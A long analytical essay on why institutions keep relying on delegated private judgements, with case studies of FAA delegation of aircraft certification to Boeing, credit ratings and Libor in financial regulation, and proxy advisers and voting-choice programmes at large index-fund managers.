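The aircraft that the FAA certified with the help of designees have been extremely safe. Only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018. The international reviewers credited much of this record to the certification process. The record is weaker evidence for the 2005 system, because airlines were still flying many aircraft designed before then and safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control.

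A better argument for delegation is that it frees the FAA's engineers from tasks such as approving seats, so they have more time for flight controls. The manufacturer's engineers probably know the seats better anyway. Other countries' regulators delegate for the same reason. The international reviewers wanted the FAA more directly involved in matters critical to safety, but took no position on whether the delegation system as a whole was desirable.

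Unions representing FAA staff disagreed. In a 2017 report they argued that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own designs correctly, and that audits months or years later were unlikely to find what it had missed. The MAX case supports their argument. But it does not show that delegating the seats was a mistake, because the argument for delegation depends on the FAA keeping the riskiest work, and the FAA gave up reviewing the safety documents for a new flight-control system.

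### Taking back the final certificate

Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate before the manufacturer can deliver it. The FAA had let Boeing issue these certificates itself, and it needed nobody's consent to end that arrangement. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022.

Congress went further on 27 December 2020, repealing the instruction to "delegate fully" a little over two years after adopting it. The new law requires the FAA to audit each company's unit at least every seven years and to assign its own safety advisers to the representatives at large manufacturers. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a representative from talking to the agency's staff. From January 2022 the FAA had to approve each new representative a company selected for design work. Boeing and other manufacturers had objected to this sort of individual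 review in 2005.

Boeing later said it had supported putting the law into effect, and critics complained that the FAA was slow to do so, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FAA’s ‘cozy’ relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout*. But the company still had influence over the agency. A Senate Commerce Committee staff investigation found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running those tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again.

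In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. OPB's *‘Cozy’ relationship between Boeing and US draws scrutiny amid 737 Max 9* (2024) reports that the accident raised doubts about whether the reforms had gone far enough. The FAA had itself issued the certificates for every new MAX since 2019, but taking back this final check was not enough to catch the fault. After the accident, the agency limited MAX production and put more inspectors in the factory.

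On 29 September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality was similar whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

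This is better evidence than the FAA offered in 2005, when it only asserted that designees' approvals were as good as its own. But the FAA was closely monitoring the factory throughout, so Boeing's work in its own weeks may not show how it will behave with less supervision. The agency also published no figures with the announcement, and some production faults appear only after an aircraft has been flying for months.

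The comparison also has little bearing on what went wrong with MCAS. Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority* points out that these certificates cover individual aircraft, and that letting Boeing issue them again does not mean it is again certifying designs. The flaw in MCAS was in the design, so an inspector checking a finished MAX in 2018 could have found that Boeing had built it exactly as approved even though it was dangerous.

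### Lobbying or missing engineers

The FAA approved the MAX 19 months before the 2018 law, so the law cannot explain why the agency delegated so much of the aircraft's certification. Informal pressure may be part of the reason. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, though, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

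The law is still the clearest sign of organised defence in this case. A shortage of engineers might justify delegating a task, but it does not explain why Congress made the task harder to take back, a change the industry had asked for over the FAA's objections. After two crashes, Congress removed the provision, but the FAA went on delegating. If the system had depended mainly on Boeing's lobbying, the FAA would probably have taken back much more in 2019 and 2020, when the company's reputation was at its lowest.

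A shortage of staff explains this better. If each of Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent only a tenth of the working week (a hypothetical share) on FAA work, the agency would need 150 full-time people to replace them, more than six times the number of engineers in its Boeing office. In 2021 the inspector general found that those engineers were still struggling to do their own certification work while overseeing Boeing's.

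Hiring would solve only part of the problem, because engineers learn to judge a new system by reviewing systems like it. As the FAA delegated more reviews, its own engineers had fewer chances to learn. Delegation therefore becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, even if nobody lobbies for it. The unions said that a reorganisation the FAA was planning in 2017 would cut its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. The 2018 law would have made the loss of expertise more serious, because the FAA would have needed evidence of a problem to take back a task, and engineers who no longer reviewed the system were unlikely to find any.

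The FAA had issued airworthiness certificates for the MAX itself for six years, so lost expertise does not explain why it let Boeing issue them again. Boeing had a reason to want this authority back, since it has orders for more than 4,800 MAX aircraft and depends on deliveries for its revenue, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. The FAA would be unlikely to mention pressure from Boeing in its announcements, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that there was none. But the FAA's stated reason, that it would rather use its inspectors elsewhere, is plausible and is the same one it gave in 2005. The FAA itself gains from delegating in this case, so it may need no persuasion.

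The FAA is also extending the system beyond Boeing. In November 2025 it issued new procedures that will eventually replace some individual designees with authorised organisations. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) quotes the agency's explanation that managing organisations is "more efficient for the FAA" than managing many individuals.

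## Credit ratings and Libor: two private judgements the financial system came to rely on

The FAA kept delegating partly because doing so suited it, and financial regulators and investors had a similar reason to rely on two judgements that private firms were already making. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate that a panel of banks estimated every working day. Both were easy to look up and cite, so rules and contracts came to depend on them. Ratings lost much of their credibility when top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Libor had lost its credibility by 2012, when investigators showed that banks had been rigging it. Libor no longer exists, but ratings still matter a great deal, despite a 2010 US law meant to end official reliance on them. The firms that made the judgements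 did not lead the public defence of their role in either case.

### How an opinion became a licence

Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates the safest borrowers AAA and those in default D. Ratings of BBB- or higher are "investment grade". John Moody began grading railway bonds with letters in 1909. By the end of the 1920s, agencies rated nearly all the bonds on the US market, according to a letter from the company he founded, Moody's Investors Service (2008).

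Regulators then began using the scale in their own rules. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tied stockbrokers' capital requirements to ratings and so had to decide whose ratings counted. It recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

Under the capital rule, a broker had to hold a minimum amount of capital. When calculating its capital, it had to deduct a percentage of the value of each bond it owned, and the percentage was smaller for investment-grade bonds. Suppose the deduction was 5 per cent for investment-grade bonds and 15 per cent for others (these figures are invented). A broker with $100 million of bonds would deduct $5 million if they were investment grade and $15 million if not. An investment-grade rating would therefore give the broker $10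 million more capital under the rule, even if the rating contained no new information about the borrower. By 2008, 44 SEC rules and forms referred to ratings, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Faces Opposition on Rating Service References* (2008).

In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) calls such ratings "regulatory licenses". Partnoy, a law professor who has criticised the agencies since the 1990s, argues that issuers pay for ratings mainly because they give access to regulated investors. He points out that rating was a small and not very profitable business before regulators relied on it. In 2015 Moody's had an operating margin of 42 per cent.

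The older view is that agencies prosper because investors trust them. Moody's argues this, and evidence from the 1920s supports it, since the agencies had a large market before any rule required their ratings. But Moody's also concedes much of Partnoy's case. It told the SEC that official recognition made different agencies' ratings interchangeable, which weakened the incentive to be accurate and let agencies compete by offering higher ratings. By then the agencies had been charging bond issuers, rather than investors, for more than 30 years.

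The agencies do not seem to have planned this. S&P said it never asked the SEC to write ratings into its rules, and that the SEC's staff had recognised S&P on their own initiative. The statement is self-serving, but regulators had their own reason to use ratings, which saved them from judging thousands of bonds themselves.

### Who objected in 2008

On 1 July 2008 the SEC proposed removing ratings from many of its rules. The proposal that drew the most attention concerned money-market funds, which hold short-term debt and try to keep each share worth $1. A fund could buy only securities with one of the two highest short-term ratings. Its board, or managers acting for the board, also had to decide that each security carried minimal credit risk. The SEC wanted to drop the ratings test and rely on that decision alone.

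The Investment Company Institute, the fund companies' trade association, "strongly opposed" the change (ICI, 2008). Crane Data, a trade newsletter, found the industry's early comments unanimously opposed. The SEC received 66 letters on its proposals for funds and investment advisers, and most opposed them, according to its *References to Ratings of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009). When the SEC asked in 2003 whether to keep the ratings test for money-market funds, most respondents also wanted to keep it.

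Stockbrokers reacted similarly. The SEC proposed that they judge for themselves the risk of the bonds they held when calculating capital, though they could still have used ratings to do so. But most commenters opposed the change, including the broker Charles Schwab and the securities industry's main trade association. A third proposal would have dropped the requirement that companies have investment-grade ratings to use a quick procedure for selling bonds. Boeing's finance arm and several electricity companies were among those who wanted to keep the requirement.

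The two largest agencies did not join them. Moody's wrote that it had long supported ending the use of ratings in regulation and still did, though it advised against removing every reference at once in such a fragile market. Inside Mortgage Finance listed S&P as an opponent, but the letter from Standard & Poor's (2008) does not really support that. In it, S&P said there were good grounds for a review and urged the SEC to listen to the firms that used the rules. A year later, Standard & Poor's (2009) wrote that it "does not advocate retaining references" to ratings in regulations, and that the SEC should remove them case by case.

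Smaller agencies were less relaxed. DBRS and Realpoint opposed taking ratings out of the capital rule. In 2003 Fitch had called the official recognition system valuable, though it complained that it could not win enough business away from Moody's and S&P. A lesser-known agency probably gains more from an official endorsement.

On the public record, users resisted more than the biggest agencies did. This fits poorly with Olson's theory, which would predict resistance from Moody's and S&P, since they and Fitch issued almost 99 per cent of all ratings from recognised agencies in 2008. The two may have seen no need to fight because their customers were already objecting, and any private lobbying would not appear in comment letters. They also had reasons to mean what they wrote. S&P expected investors to go on using its ratings whatever the rules required, and Moody's feared that regulators who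 depended on ratings would start telling agencies how to produce them.

### What the funds were defending

The funds' letters are harder to explain as a wish to avoid work, because the rule already required them to assess each security themselves. They mainly argued that ratings set a minimum standard that did not depend on anyone's discretion. A fund that buys riskier debt can offer a higher return and draw customers from its rivals. If that debt goes bad, frightened savers may withdraw from all funds, including the careful ones. This is a serious argument, and some people who did not manage portfolios agreed with it. Pedrotty (2008), writing for the trade union federation AFL-CIO, warned that the failure of one fund could freeze credit throughout the economy.

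Something like this happened within two weeks of the deadline for comments. On 16 September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, which held $785 million of debt from the bankrupt bank Lehman Brothers, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds that week, according to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reform* (2009). Neither the ratings test nor the fund's own judgement had kept Lehman's debt out of the fund, and the SEC's proposal would have removed the test and left only the fund's judgement.

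A ratings test also protects the people who apply it. If a borrower defaults, a board that met the test can point to the rating instead of having to defend its own analysis. The funds did not give this as a reason, but it would explain why they wanted to keep a test that duplicated work they were supposed to be doing.

Removing the ratings would have left brokers to rate their own bonds, and they had a conflict of interest as well. Lawyers from the American Bar Association warned that brokers would overrate the bonds in order to hold less capital. Schwab added that the SEC would have to inspect each firm's methods.

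The SEC could have changed its rules without the consent of the funds, the brokers or the agencies. It removed a few minor references to ratings in October 2009 and postponed the rest. Early in 2010 it told the boards of money-market funds to designate at least four agencies whose ratings they would use, a version of an idea fund companies had suggested. Kathleen Casey, an SEC commissioner, objected that the new rule "further embeds" ratings.

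### Section 939A and what it left

Congress overruled the SEC that July. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the financial crisis, required every federal agency to replace references to ratings in its rules with whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate.

Bank regulators went furthest, and a bank must now establish for itself that a borrower can pay and that the risk of default is low, with more research for larger or more complicated investments. It may consult ratings and buy analysis, but it must also consider other evidence and make the final decision itself. Credit union regulators suggested alternatives to ratings such as the *credit spread*, the extra interest investors demand for lending to a risky borrower. The SEC did not finish rewriting the money-market fund rule until 2015. A fund must now consider a borrower's finances, access to cash,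 ability to survive a shock and competitive position, though it must still report ratings to the SEC in some circumstances.

Partnoy found many references to credit ratings still in force in 2017. Some were in laws passed by Congress, one of which requires large road projects to have investment-grade ratings from two agencies before they can get certain federal credit. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule that depended on a rating of BBB- or better. Section 939A also did not apply to state laws, and several states kept ratings in theirs.

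Section 939A did not bind other countries either. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, lets national regulators use ratings to decide how much capital a bank needs. Under its standard method, a loan to an AAA-rated company counts at 20 per cent of its value, while a loan to an unrated company normally counts at 100 per cent. With a minimum capital requirement of 8 per cent, a bank needs $1.6 million of capital for a $100 million loan to the AAA-rated company and $8 million for the same loan to the unrated one. Section 939A prevents American regulators from using this method, but European regulators use it. Partnoy notes that European financial institutions resisted when European regulators tried to rely less on ratings.

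Many investors also rely on ratings when no regulator requires it. In late 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, limited itself to ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch and set a minimum average rating for its bonds. Los Angeles County adopted a detailed list of minimum ratings the following year. No rating agency had to campaign for this, because an investment committee needs a rule that its managers can follow and its auditors can check, and a minimum rating is easy to write down.

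Partnoy thinks this is a habit left over from decades of regulation, and a harmful one because investors learn so little from ratings. He, Mark Flannery and Joel Houston found that prices for insurance against default reflected new information much faster than ratings did. The agencies reply that borrowers with low ratings do default more often. Partnoy answers that anyone could produce ratings with the same pattern by following market prices.

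He also points to Moody's shares, which rose about 355 per cent between the passage of Dodd-Frank and January 2017, while the market rose 112 per cent. This shows that the law did not hurt Moody's, but it does not show that the company's profits came from official references to ratings. If they had, removing some of those references should have hurt the company. The rise fits at least as well with S&P's prediction that customers would stay.

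The large agencies did fight over liability. If a company includes an expert's opinion in the documents for a bond sale and that opinion is misleading, investors can sue the expert. An SEC rule had exempted recognised agencies. In 2009 S&P objected to being treated as an expert, and Fitch proposed banning all ratings from the documents instead. When Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities, so new sales of these stalled until the SEC's staff allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. Partnoy says the agencies' lobbying helped to gut the reform. This was organised defence, but the agencies were protecting their exemption from lawsuits rather than their place in the rules.

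### Asking the banks

Libor began as a convenience for lenders. A bank that made a long loan in London wanted the interest to follow its own borrowing costs, so it needed a figure for what banks paid to borrow from each other. In 1986 the British Bankers' Association began publishing one. Each morning a panel of large banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks in a given currency and for a given period, such as three months. The association discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

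Lenders all over the world then wrote the result into their contracts. A company might pay three-month Libor plus two percentage points on a loan, and some mortgages worked the same way. Estimates of the contracts' total face value usually run to hundreds of trillions of dollars. Most of that was in derivatives, where the parties exchange only interest payments, not the full amount.

A single bank could move the average even though the highest and lowest submissions were discarded. Suppose eight banks submit rates from 4.00 to 4.07 per cent, each 0.01 apart. Without the two lowest and two highest, the average is 4.035. If the bank that submitted 4.05 had submitted 3.95 instead, its rate would have been discarded, but 4.01 would have moved into the middle group and the average would have been 4.025. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

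Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates for figures that would help their own trading positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to avoid looking desperate for cash. Barclays paid about $450 million to British and American authorities in June 2012 over both practices, and other banks paid fines in several countries, as WealthBriefingAsia notes. The criminal cases have fared less well on appeal. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader to go to prison, because the judge had misdirected the jury.

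These traders and banks gained from the financial system's reliance on Libor only while their rigging was secret. They could not openly lobby to keep rigging the rate, and once the scandal broke, the banks were left with the legal risk of submitting estimates.

### A regulator that had to beg

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the regulation of Libor in April 2013, and the rules for submitting estimates became much stricter. The remaining problem was that banks had almost stopped doing the kind of borrowing from each other that Libor was meant to measure. In *The future of LIBOR*, a speech he gave as head of the FCA, Andrew Bailey (2017) described one rate that about a dozen banks estimated every day. In all of 2016, those banks had together made only 15 loans that might have counted towards it.

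The banks were uncomfortable about giving estimates with so little to base them on, and many wanted to stop. Bailey said he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time persuading them to stay. If one bank left, others might follow, and people with Libor contracts could have no agreed way to work out what they owed. The FCA could force banks to contribute, but only for a limited period.

The recipients were trying to hand back their authority, and a regulator that thought the arrangement unsound was asking them to keep it, which is the opposite of what the cui bono objection would lead us to expect. Users had no great attachment to Libor either. Bailey found that they mostly chose it because other people used it and because contracts based on other rates were harder to trade. Each user was better off staying until the rest moved. Libor lasted for years after the scandal with hardly anyone defending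 it, which makes it an unusually clear case of persistence through switching costs.

### Four steps to remove Libor

The first step was to agree on substitutes. In April 2017 a British working group chose SONIA, a rate for overnight loans in sterling. In June an American committee chose what became the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculate these rates from actual transactions, so no bank has to give an opinion.

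Bailey then set a deadline, announcing in a speech that after the end of 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to contribute to Libor. He had seen in Switzerland that people could know for some time that a rate would end and still do little until they had a date. Central banks and regulators coordinated the change through an international group that Bailey led with Jay Powell of the Federal Reserve. The trade association for the American corporate loan market, LSTA (2017), responded to the speech by promising to stay involved in developing a new rate rather than defending the old one.

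In March 2021 the FCA confirmed that the main dollar rates would continue until 30 June 2023, 18 months later than planned, according to Mayer Brown's *Fed Adopts Final Rule Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022). The delay gave many old contracts time to expire.

Some contracts would not expire in time, and nobody could realistically renegotiate them all. Many had no useful provision for Libor's disappearance. Under some, a variable interest rate would have become fixed, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act*. As the third step, Congress therefore passed a law in March 2022 to insert a rate based on SOFR into contracts without a workable substitute. The Federal Reserve (2022) issued the detailed rule that December.

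SOFR is usually lower than Libor was, because it covers a single night and the lender holds collateral. To avoid a windfall for borrowers, the law adds a fixed amount based on the typical gap between the two rates over five years. For three-month Libor this is 0.26161 percentage points. If SOFR is 5 per cent, a borrower who used to pay Libor plus two points now pays about 7.26 per cent. The law also protects people who choose SOFR for a contract from being sued over the choice (Diamond, 2022, *The End is Near*).

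The banks on the dollar panel finally made their last submissions on 30 June 2023. The FCA had a formula-based imitation of Libor published until September 2024 for a few remaining contracts.

### Why Libor ended and ratings did not

The most obvious difference is what the recipients earned and risked. Panel banks received no fee for their estimates and could face heavy fines over them. Agencies sold their ratings at a large profit and mostly escaped liability to investors in new bonds. They did face some legal risk, and S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims about its ratings before the crisis, but a very profitable business could bear that cost. The agencies' refusal in 2010 suggests that they might have been as keen to leave as the banks were if they had been liable for every rating in a bond sale.

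The substitutes also differed. A lender can replace Libor with SOFR, which is another number, without having to make a judgement. Replacing a rating requires someone to judge whether a borrower is safe, record the reasons and take the blame if the judgement is wrong. Credit spreads could provide a number instead, but they move every day, and a fund whose rules depended on them might have to sell in the middle of a panic.

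Officials also coordinated the end of Libor much more closely than the move away from credit ratings. They set an end date for each rate and worked across borders, and Congress dealt with the remaining contracts. Section 939A required each federal agency to find its own substitutes for ratings, but it set no date for ratings themselves to end, so investors could go on using them.

Because all three differences favour the same outcome, two cases cannot show how much each one mattered. In Libor's case, liability and a substitute were not enough on their own. The banks had faced liability since 2012 and SONIA had existed since 1997, but sterling contracts kept using Libor until officials set a date. A date might not have been enough for ratings, though, because agencies would have kept selling them and investors would still have wanted them.

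People who would have to resume the work are likely to oppose reversing a shift of this kind. In 2008 these were fund boards, which were formally responsible for judging what they bought, and brokers, whom the SEC had spared from judging their own bonds. They knew the rules well, some of their objections were good, and nobody could dismiss them as outsiders protecting a profit. Similarly, if the hospital's new chair asks the five doctors to go back to reading every file, one of them may be the first to complain.

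## Shareholder votes: one recipient fought to keep its influence, another offered votes back

In 2008 American fund companies fought to keep a rule that spared them some of the work of judging bonds. Since 2022 three of the largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have been offering to hand customers the decision on how to vote the shares in their index funds. Many of those customers can now choose a voting policy. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the biggest firm advising fund managers on how to vote, went to court when regulators tried to restrict it. Republican politicians have attacked both ISS and the fund managers, so political pressure alone cannot explain why they reacted differently.

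### How savers' votes reached two advisory firms

Shareholders can usually vote on a company's directors, its executives' pay and any merger. When people invest through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list, the fund owns the shares and its manager votes instead of the investors. According to MyChesCo's *Vanguard Expands Investor Choice Program to Include Flagship 500 Index Fund*, Vanguard launched the first index fund for ordinary savers in 1976. Savers moved into these funds because they were cheap and simple, and probably few thought about the votes.

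By 2017, institutions such as funds and pension schemes owned 70 per cent of the shares in American public companies and voted 91 per cent of them, according to *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (2018). Individuals owned the other 30 per cent and voted 29 per cent of theirs. On these figures, institutions cast about 88 per cent of all votes.

Vanguard voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies in its latest reporting year, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). An index fund gains little by studying any one proposal, because rival funds that track the same list of companies gain just as much from a good decision. *Proxy advisers* do the research once and sell it to many managers (a proxy is the authority to vote for someone else). One adviser, ISS, has more than 1,500 institutional clients, who vote at 50,000 meetings around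 the world, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026). Its main rival is Glass Lewis.

The SEC then gave managers another reason to buy advice. Its 2003 rule, *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers*, required managers who vote for clients to adopt policies designed to serve those clients' best interests. A manager's own interests can conflict with its clients'. For example, a manager that runs a company's pension plan might hesitate to vote against the company's chief executive. A companion rule made mutual funds publish their votes. The SEC (2003) wanted savers to be able to monitor their funds and hoped publicity would encourage the funds to vote in savers' interests. The Investment Company Institute objected that funds would lose the confidentiality that other institutions still had.

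Managers could comply easily by following an outside adviser. The SEC had said that it would judge a manager's policies by how well they kept conflicts of interest out of the manager's votes. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Rules Regarding Proxy Voting By Investment Advisers* suggested that managers might therefore vote according to a fixed policy based on a third party's recommendations. In 2004 the SEC's staff approved this in letters to two advisory firms, Egan-Jones and ISS. According to JD Supra, the staff said in the first letter that a manager could show it had no conflict by following an independent adviser, provided the manager had checked that the adviser was competent and impartial.

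Critics later complained that the letters had unintentionally endorsed the advisers, according to Davis Polk's *In Advance of Roundtable, SEC Withdraws Letters on Investment Advisers’ Reliance* (2018). The SEC does seem to have wanted more careful voting rather than more power for ISS. But ISS itself prompted the staff's second letter, *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004), when its lawyer asked for more detail.

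The staff withdrew both letters in September 2018. A news report on the website of the lobby group ACCF called this a win for corporate lobbyists and named Exxon Mobil and Nasdaq among the advisers' critics. Seven years later, ISS and Glass Lewis still had more than 90 per cent of the market. The letters may have helped the advisers grow, but managers evidently had other reasons to keep paying them.

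### How many votes ISS moves

Proposals that ISS opposes get fewer votes. ISS may change shareholders' minds, or shareholders may already dislike the same proposals. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They studied "say on pay" votes from 2010 and 2011, in which shareholders approve or reject a company's executive pay.

At that time, ISS began by comparing each company's returns to shareholders over one and three years with the median for its industry group. It examined pay more closely only if the returns were below the median. A company just below the median should be much like one just above it, except that ISS was more likely to find fault with its pay. So if shareholder support drops suddenly at the median, ISS is the likely cause.

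The chance of a negative recommendation was 10 per cent just above the line and 25 per cent just below it, according to Malenko's (2016) summary of the research. She and Shen estimate that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. Such an estimate is the drop in average support at the line divided by the rise in the chance of a negative recommendation. For example, a drop of 3.75 points divided by 0.15 gives 25. Companies often change their pay practices once more than 20 per cent of votes go against them, so 25 points can matter even when the proposal passes.

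Malenko and Shen looked at votes where ISS did not use this rule and found no drop at the line. They found no sign that companies had manipulated their returns to get above it. The estimate applies only to pay votes at companies near the line in those two years. Malenko thinks it may hold more widely, because simpler estimates for other companies and later years are similar. This assumes that ISS and shareholders did not dislike the same proposals for the same unseen reasons.

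The estimate also doesn't show how many managers had stopped judging for themselves. Some may have read ISS's report and found it convincing. But the effect was stronger at companies whose institutional investors held small stakes or traded often. Those investors have the least reason to do their own research, which suggests that many simply followed ISS's advice. The US Government Accountability Office had heard something similar years earlier, reporting in *Corporate Shareholder Meetings* that large institutions relied on advisers less than small ones did.

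One objection is that the advisers mostly reflect what investors already want. This may be partly true, since ISS would lose clients if it kept recommending votes they disliked. Malenko and Shen's result is compatible with this, as clients may well have wanted ISS to be tough on companies with poor returns. But companies just on either side of the line had nearly the same returns, and their shareholders still voted differently when ISS made different recommendations. So clients may have shaped the policy, while ISS decided how it applied to each company.

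The advisers may also reflect some investors' preferences better than others'. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), which models how competing advisers choose their recommendations, describes them as apparently slanted towards socially responsible investors, a fairly small group. If that is right, a manager that saves money by following the standard advice may be voting for policies its own savers would not choose.

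### ISS goes to court

In 2020 the SEC adopted rules that treated voting advice as a "solicitation", the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes. Advisers could avoid the full requirements only if they met conditions such as disclosing conflicts of interest. Companies welcomed the rules, but the advisers and many of the investors who paid for their advice opposed them.

ISS challenged the SEC's position in court. In 2022, after a change of president, the SEC gave ISS most of what it wanted by dropping all the significant conditions except the disclosure of conflicts. Carlton Fields' *Proxy Advisers Win by a Nose, Eclipse Conflict Disclosure Requirement* recounts that ISS still continued the case and won in February 2024. Corporate groups tried to save the rules on appeal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting them. On 1 July 2025 three appeals judges unanimously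 ruled for ISS, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Proxy Advisory Firm Limits Violate Law, DC Circuit Says* (2025) reports. They reasoned that when Congress passed the law in 1934, "solicit" meant to try to persuade someone. A firm that gives advice at a client's request is not doing that, according to the passage quoted in *Proxy Advisor Regulation* (2025).

The advisers' opponents also turned to state laws and an executive order. Texas passed a law requiring advisers to disclose when they base a recommendation on "nonfinancial" factors, such as a company's environmental record. Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed similar laws in 2026. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14366* (White House, 2025), which accused ISS and Glass Lewis of using their power to advance "radical politically-motivated agendas". It directed the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the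 Department of Labor to consider new rules or investigate. The SEC was also to examine whether managers who follow the same adviser are acting as a group, which could require them to report their combined holdings.

ISS and Glass Lewis have fought the state laws in court, successfully so far. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) lists temporary court orders blocking the laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and, on 31 October 2026, Oklahoma. The firms argue that their advice is protected speech, and that the laws discriminate by requiring disclosures only when an adviser disagrees with a company's management. The courts have not made final rulings. Florida sued ISS in November 2025, and four more states filed lawsuits in May 2026. In April 2026 the Department of Labor warned that advisers could owe legal duties to the members of some pension plans, which would expose the advisers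 to further lawsuits.

ISS organised to defend its influence, and in court it has mostly succeeded. But its opponents were not trying to return votes to savers. Many spoke for company executives, whom the votes are supposed to hold to account. IR Impact's *From shareholder to managerial capitalism* (2026) argues that the president's order weakens shareholders in general. If ISS had lost, fund managers would still have cast savers' votes, with advice that was slower, more expensive or friendlier to the companies. The lawsuits therefore show that ISS will fight for its business, but not that it would oppose savers who wanted their votes back.

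### Votes on offer

BlackRock launched its programme, Voting Choice, in January 2022 for large clients such as pension funds and later extended it to some individuals. Vanguard and State Street followed in 2023. Most participants choose a voting policy from a short list rather than voting on individual companies. The options include always supporting the company's board and giving weight to environmental issues, and the manager votes each participant's share of the fund accordingly. If participants choose nothing, the manager decides as before.

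As Vanguard announced in September 2026, the number of investors taking part in its programme rose more than sixfold in a year, from 82,000 to 507,000. But Vanguard had also greatly increased the number of funds in the programme, and participation hardly changed as a share of the money that could take part. The figures below come from Hinks (2022), in *BlackRock expands voting choice in response to investor demand*, a web page by BlackRock and reports by Vanguard (2025) and Vanguard (2026).

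| Programme | Eligible assets | Assets taking part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, June 2022 | about $2.1 trillion | $530 billion | about 25% |
| BlackRock, June 2026 | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion | 23% |
| Vanguard, 2025 | $264 billion | $9 billion | 3% |
| Vanguard, 2026 | about $4 trillion | $151 billion | 4% |

State Street Global Advisors (2025) reported that institutions with about 12 per cent of its eligible institutional assets had joined, along with more than 25,000 American fund investors.

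The table overstates how much voting power has moved. BlackRock manages $8.79 trillion in index funds that hold shares, so clients were directing the votes on only about a tenth of that. At Vanguard, investors chose the fund's own policy for 28 per cent of the money. If that proportion held throughout the programme, investors had chosen a different policy for about $109 billion, less than 3 per cent of the eligible assets.

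Olson's theory explains the low uptake among individuals. Suppose a saver has $50,000 in an index fund, one company makes up 1 per cent of the fund, and a better board would make that company worth 2 per cent more. The saver would gain $10 if the better board won, and one small holding has almost no chance of deciding the election. Large pension funds have more at stake and employ people to consider how to vote, which probably explains much of BlackRock's lead over Vanguard. But a pension fund also votes on behalf of other people, most of whom have no say in the policy it picks.

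### What the managers gave up

A manager that offers a choice can answer critics from either side by telling them to pick another policy. This might reduce the legal and political burden of voting without the manager giving up much control. The three firms have had good reason to want this. Vanguard paid $29.5 million to settle claims by Texas and ten other Republican-led states over how it had voted at coal companies, according to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026). Its choice programme was already running by then, so the programme did not fully protect it.

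The managers' other recent changes seem meant more to reduce liability than to give up authority. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a company faces heavier reporting duties if regulators think it is trying to influence control. By the 2026 voting season, all three firms had divided the staff who decide their votes into two separate teams, which makes each team less likely to exceed the 5 per cent threshold. Crozier and his colleagues, who advise companies on winning votes, find that the two teams at each firm often still vote the same way, and that the choice programmes have made no meaningful difference to how the three firms vote.

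The managers have not used their votes very aggressively either. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it assessed at American companies. State Street Investment Management voted with company boards on about 82 per cent of management proposals in 2025, according to its *Stewardship report 2025*. Many of those proposals were routine, so a high figure would be normal for almost any investor. Still, a manager that usually votes with the board loses little when a client chooses a policy of always doing so.

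The Libor banks went much further. They wanted to stop submitting estimates altogether, and a regulator had to persuade them to stay. BlackRock and Vanguard have kept the votes of everyone who does not respond, and they must have known that most people would not. Their reaction to a requirement for *mirror voting* would better show whether they want to keep their influence. Under one version, a fund would vote all its shares in proportion to the instructions it received from savers. If 60 per cent of those instructions favoured a director, so would 60 per cent of the fund's votes, and the manager would have no say. Crozier and his colleagues report growing interest in the idea.

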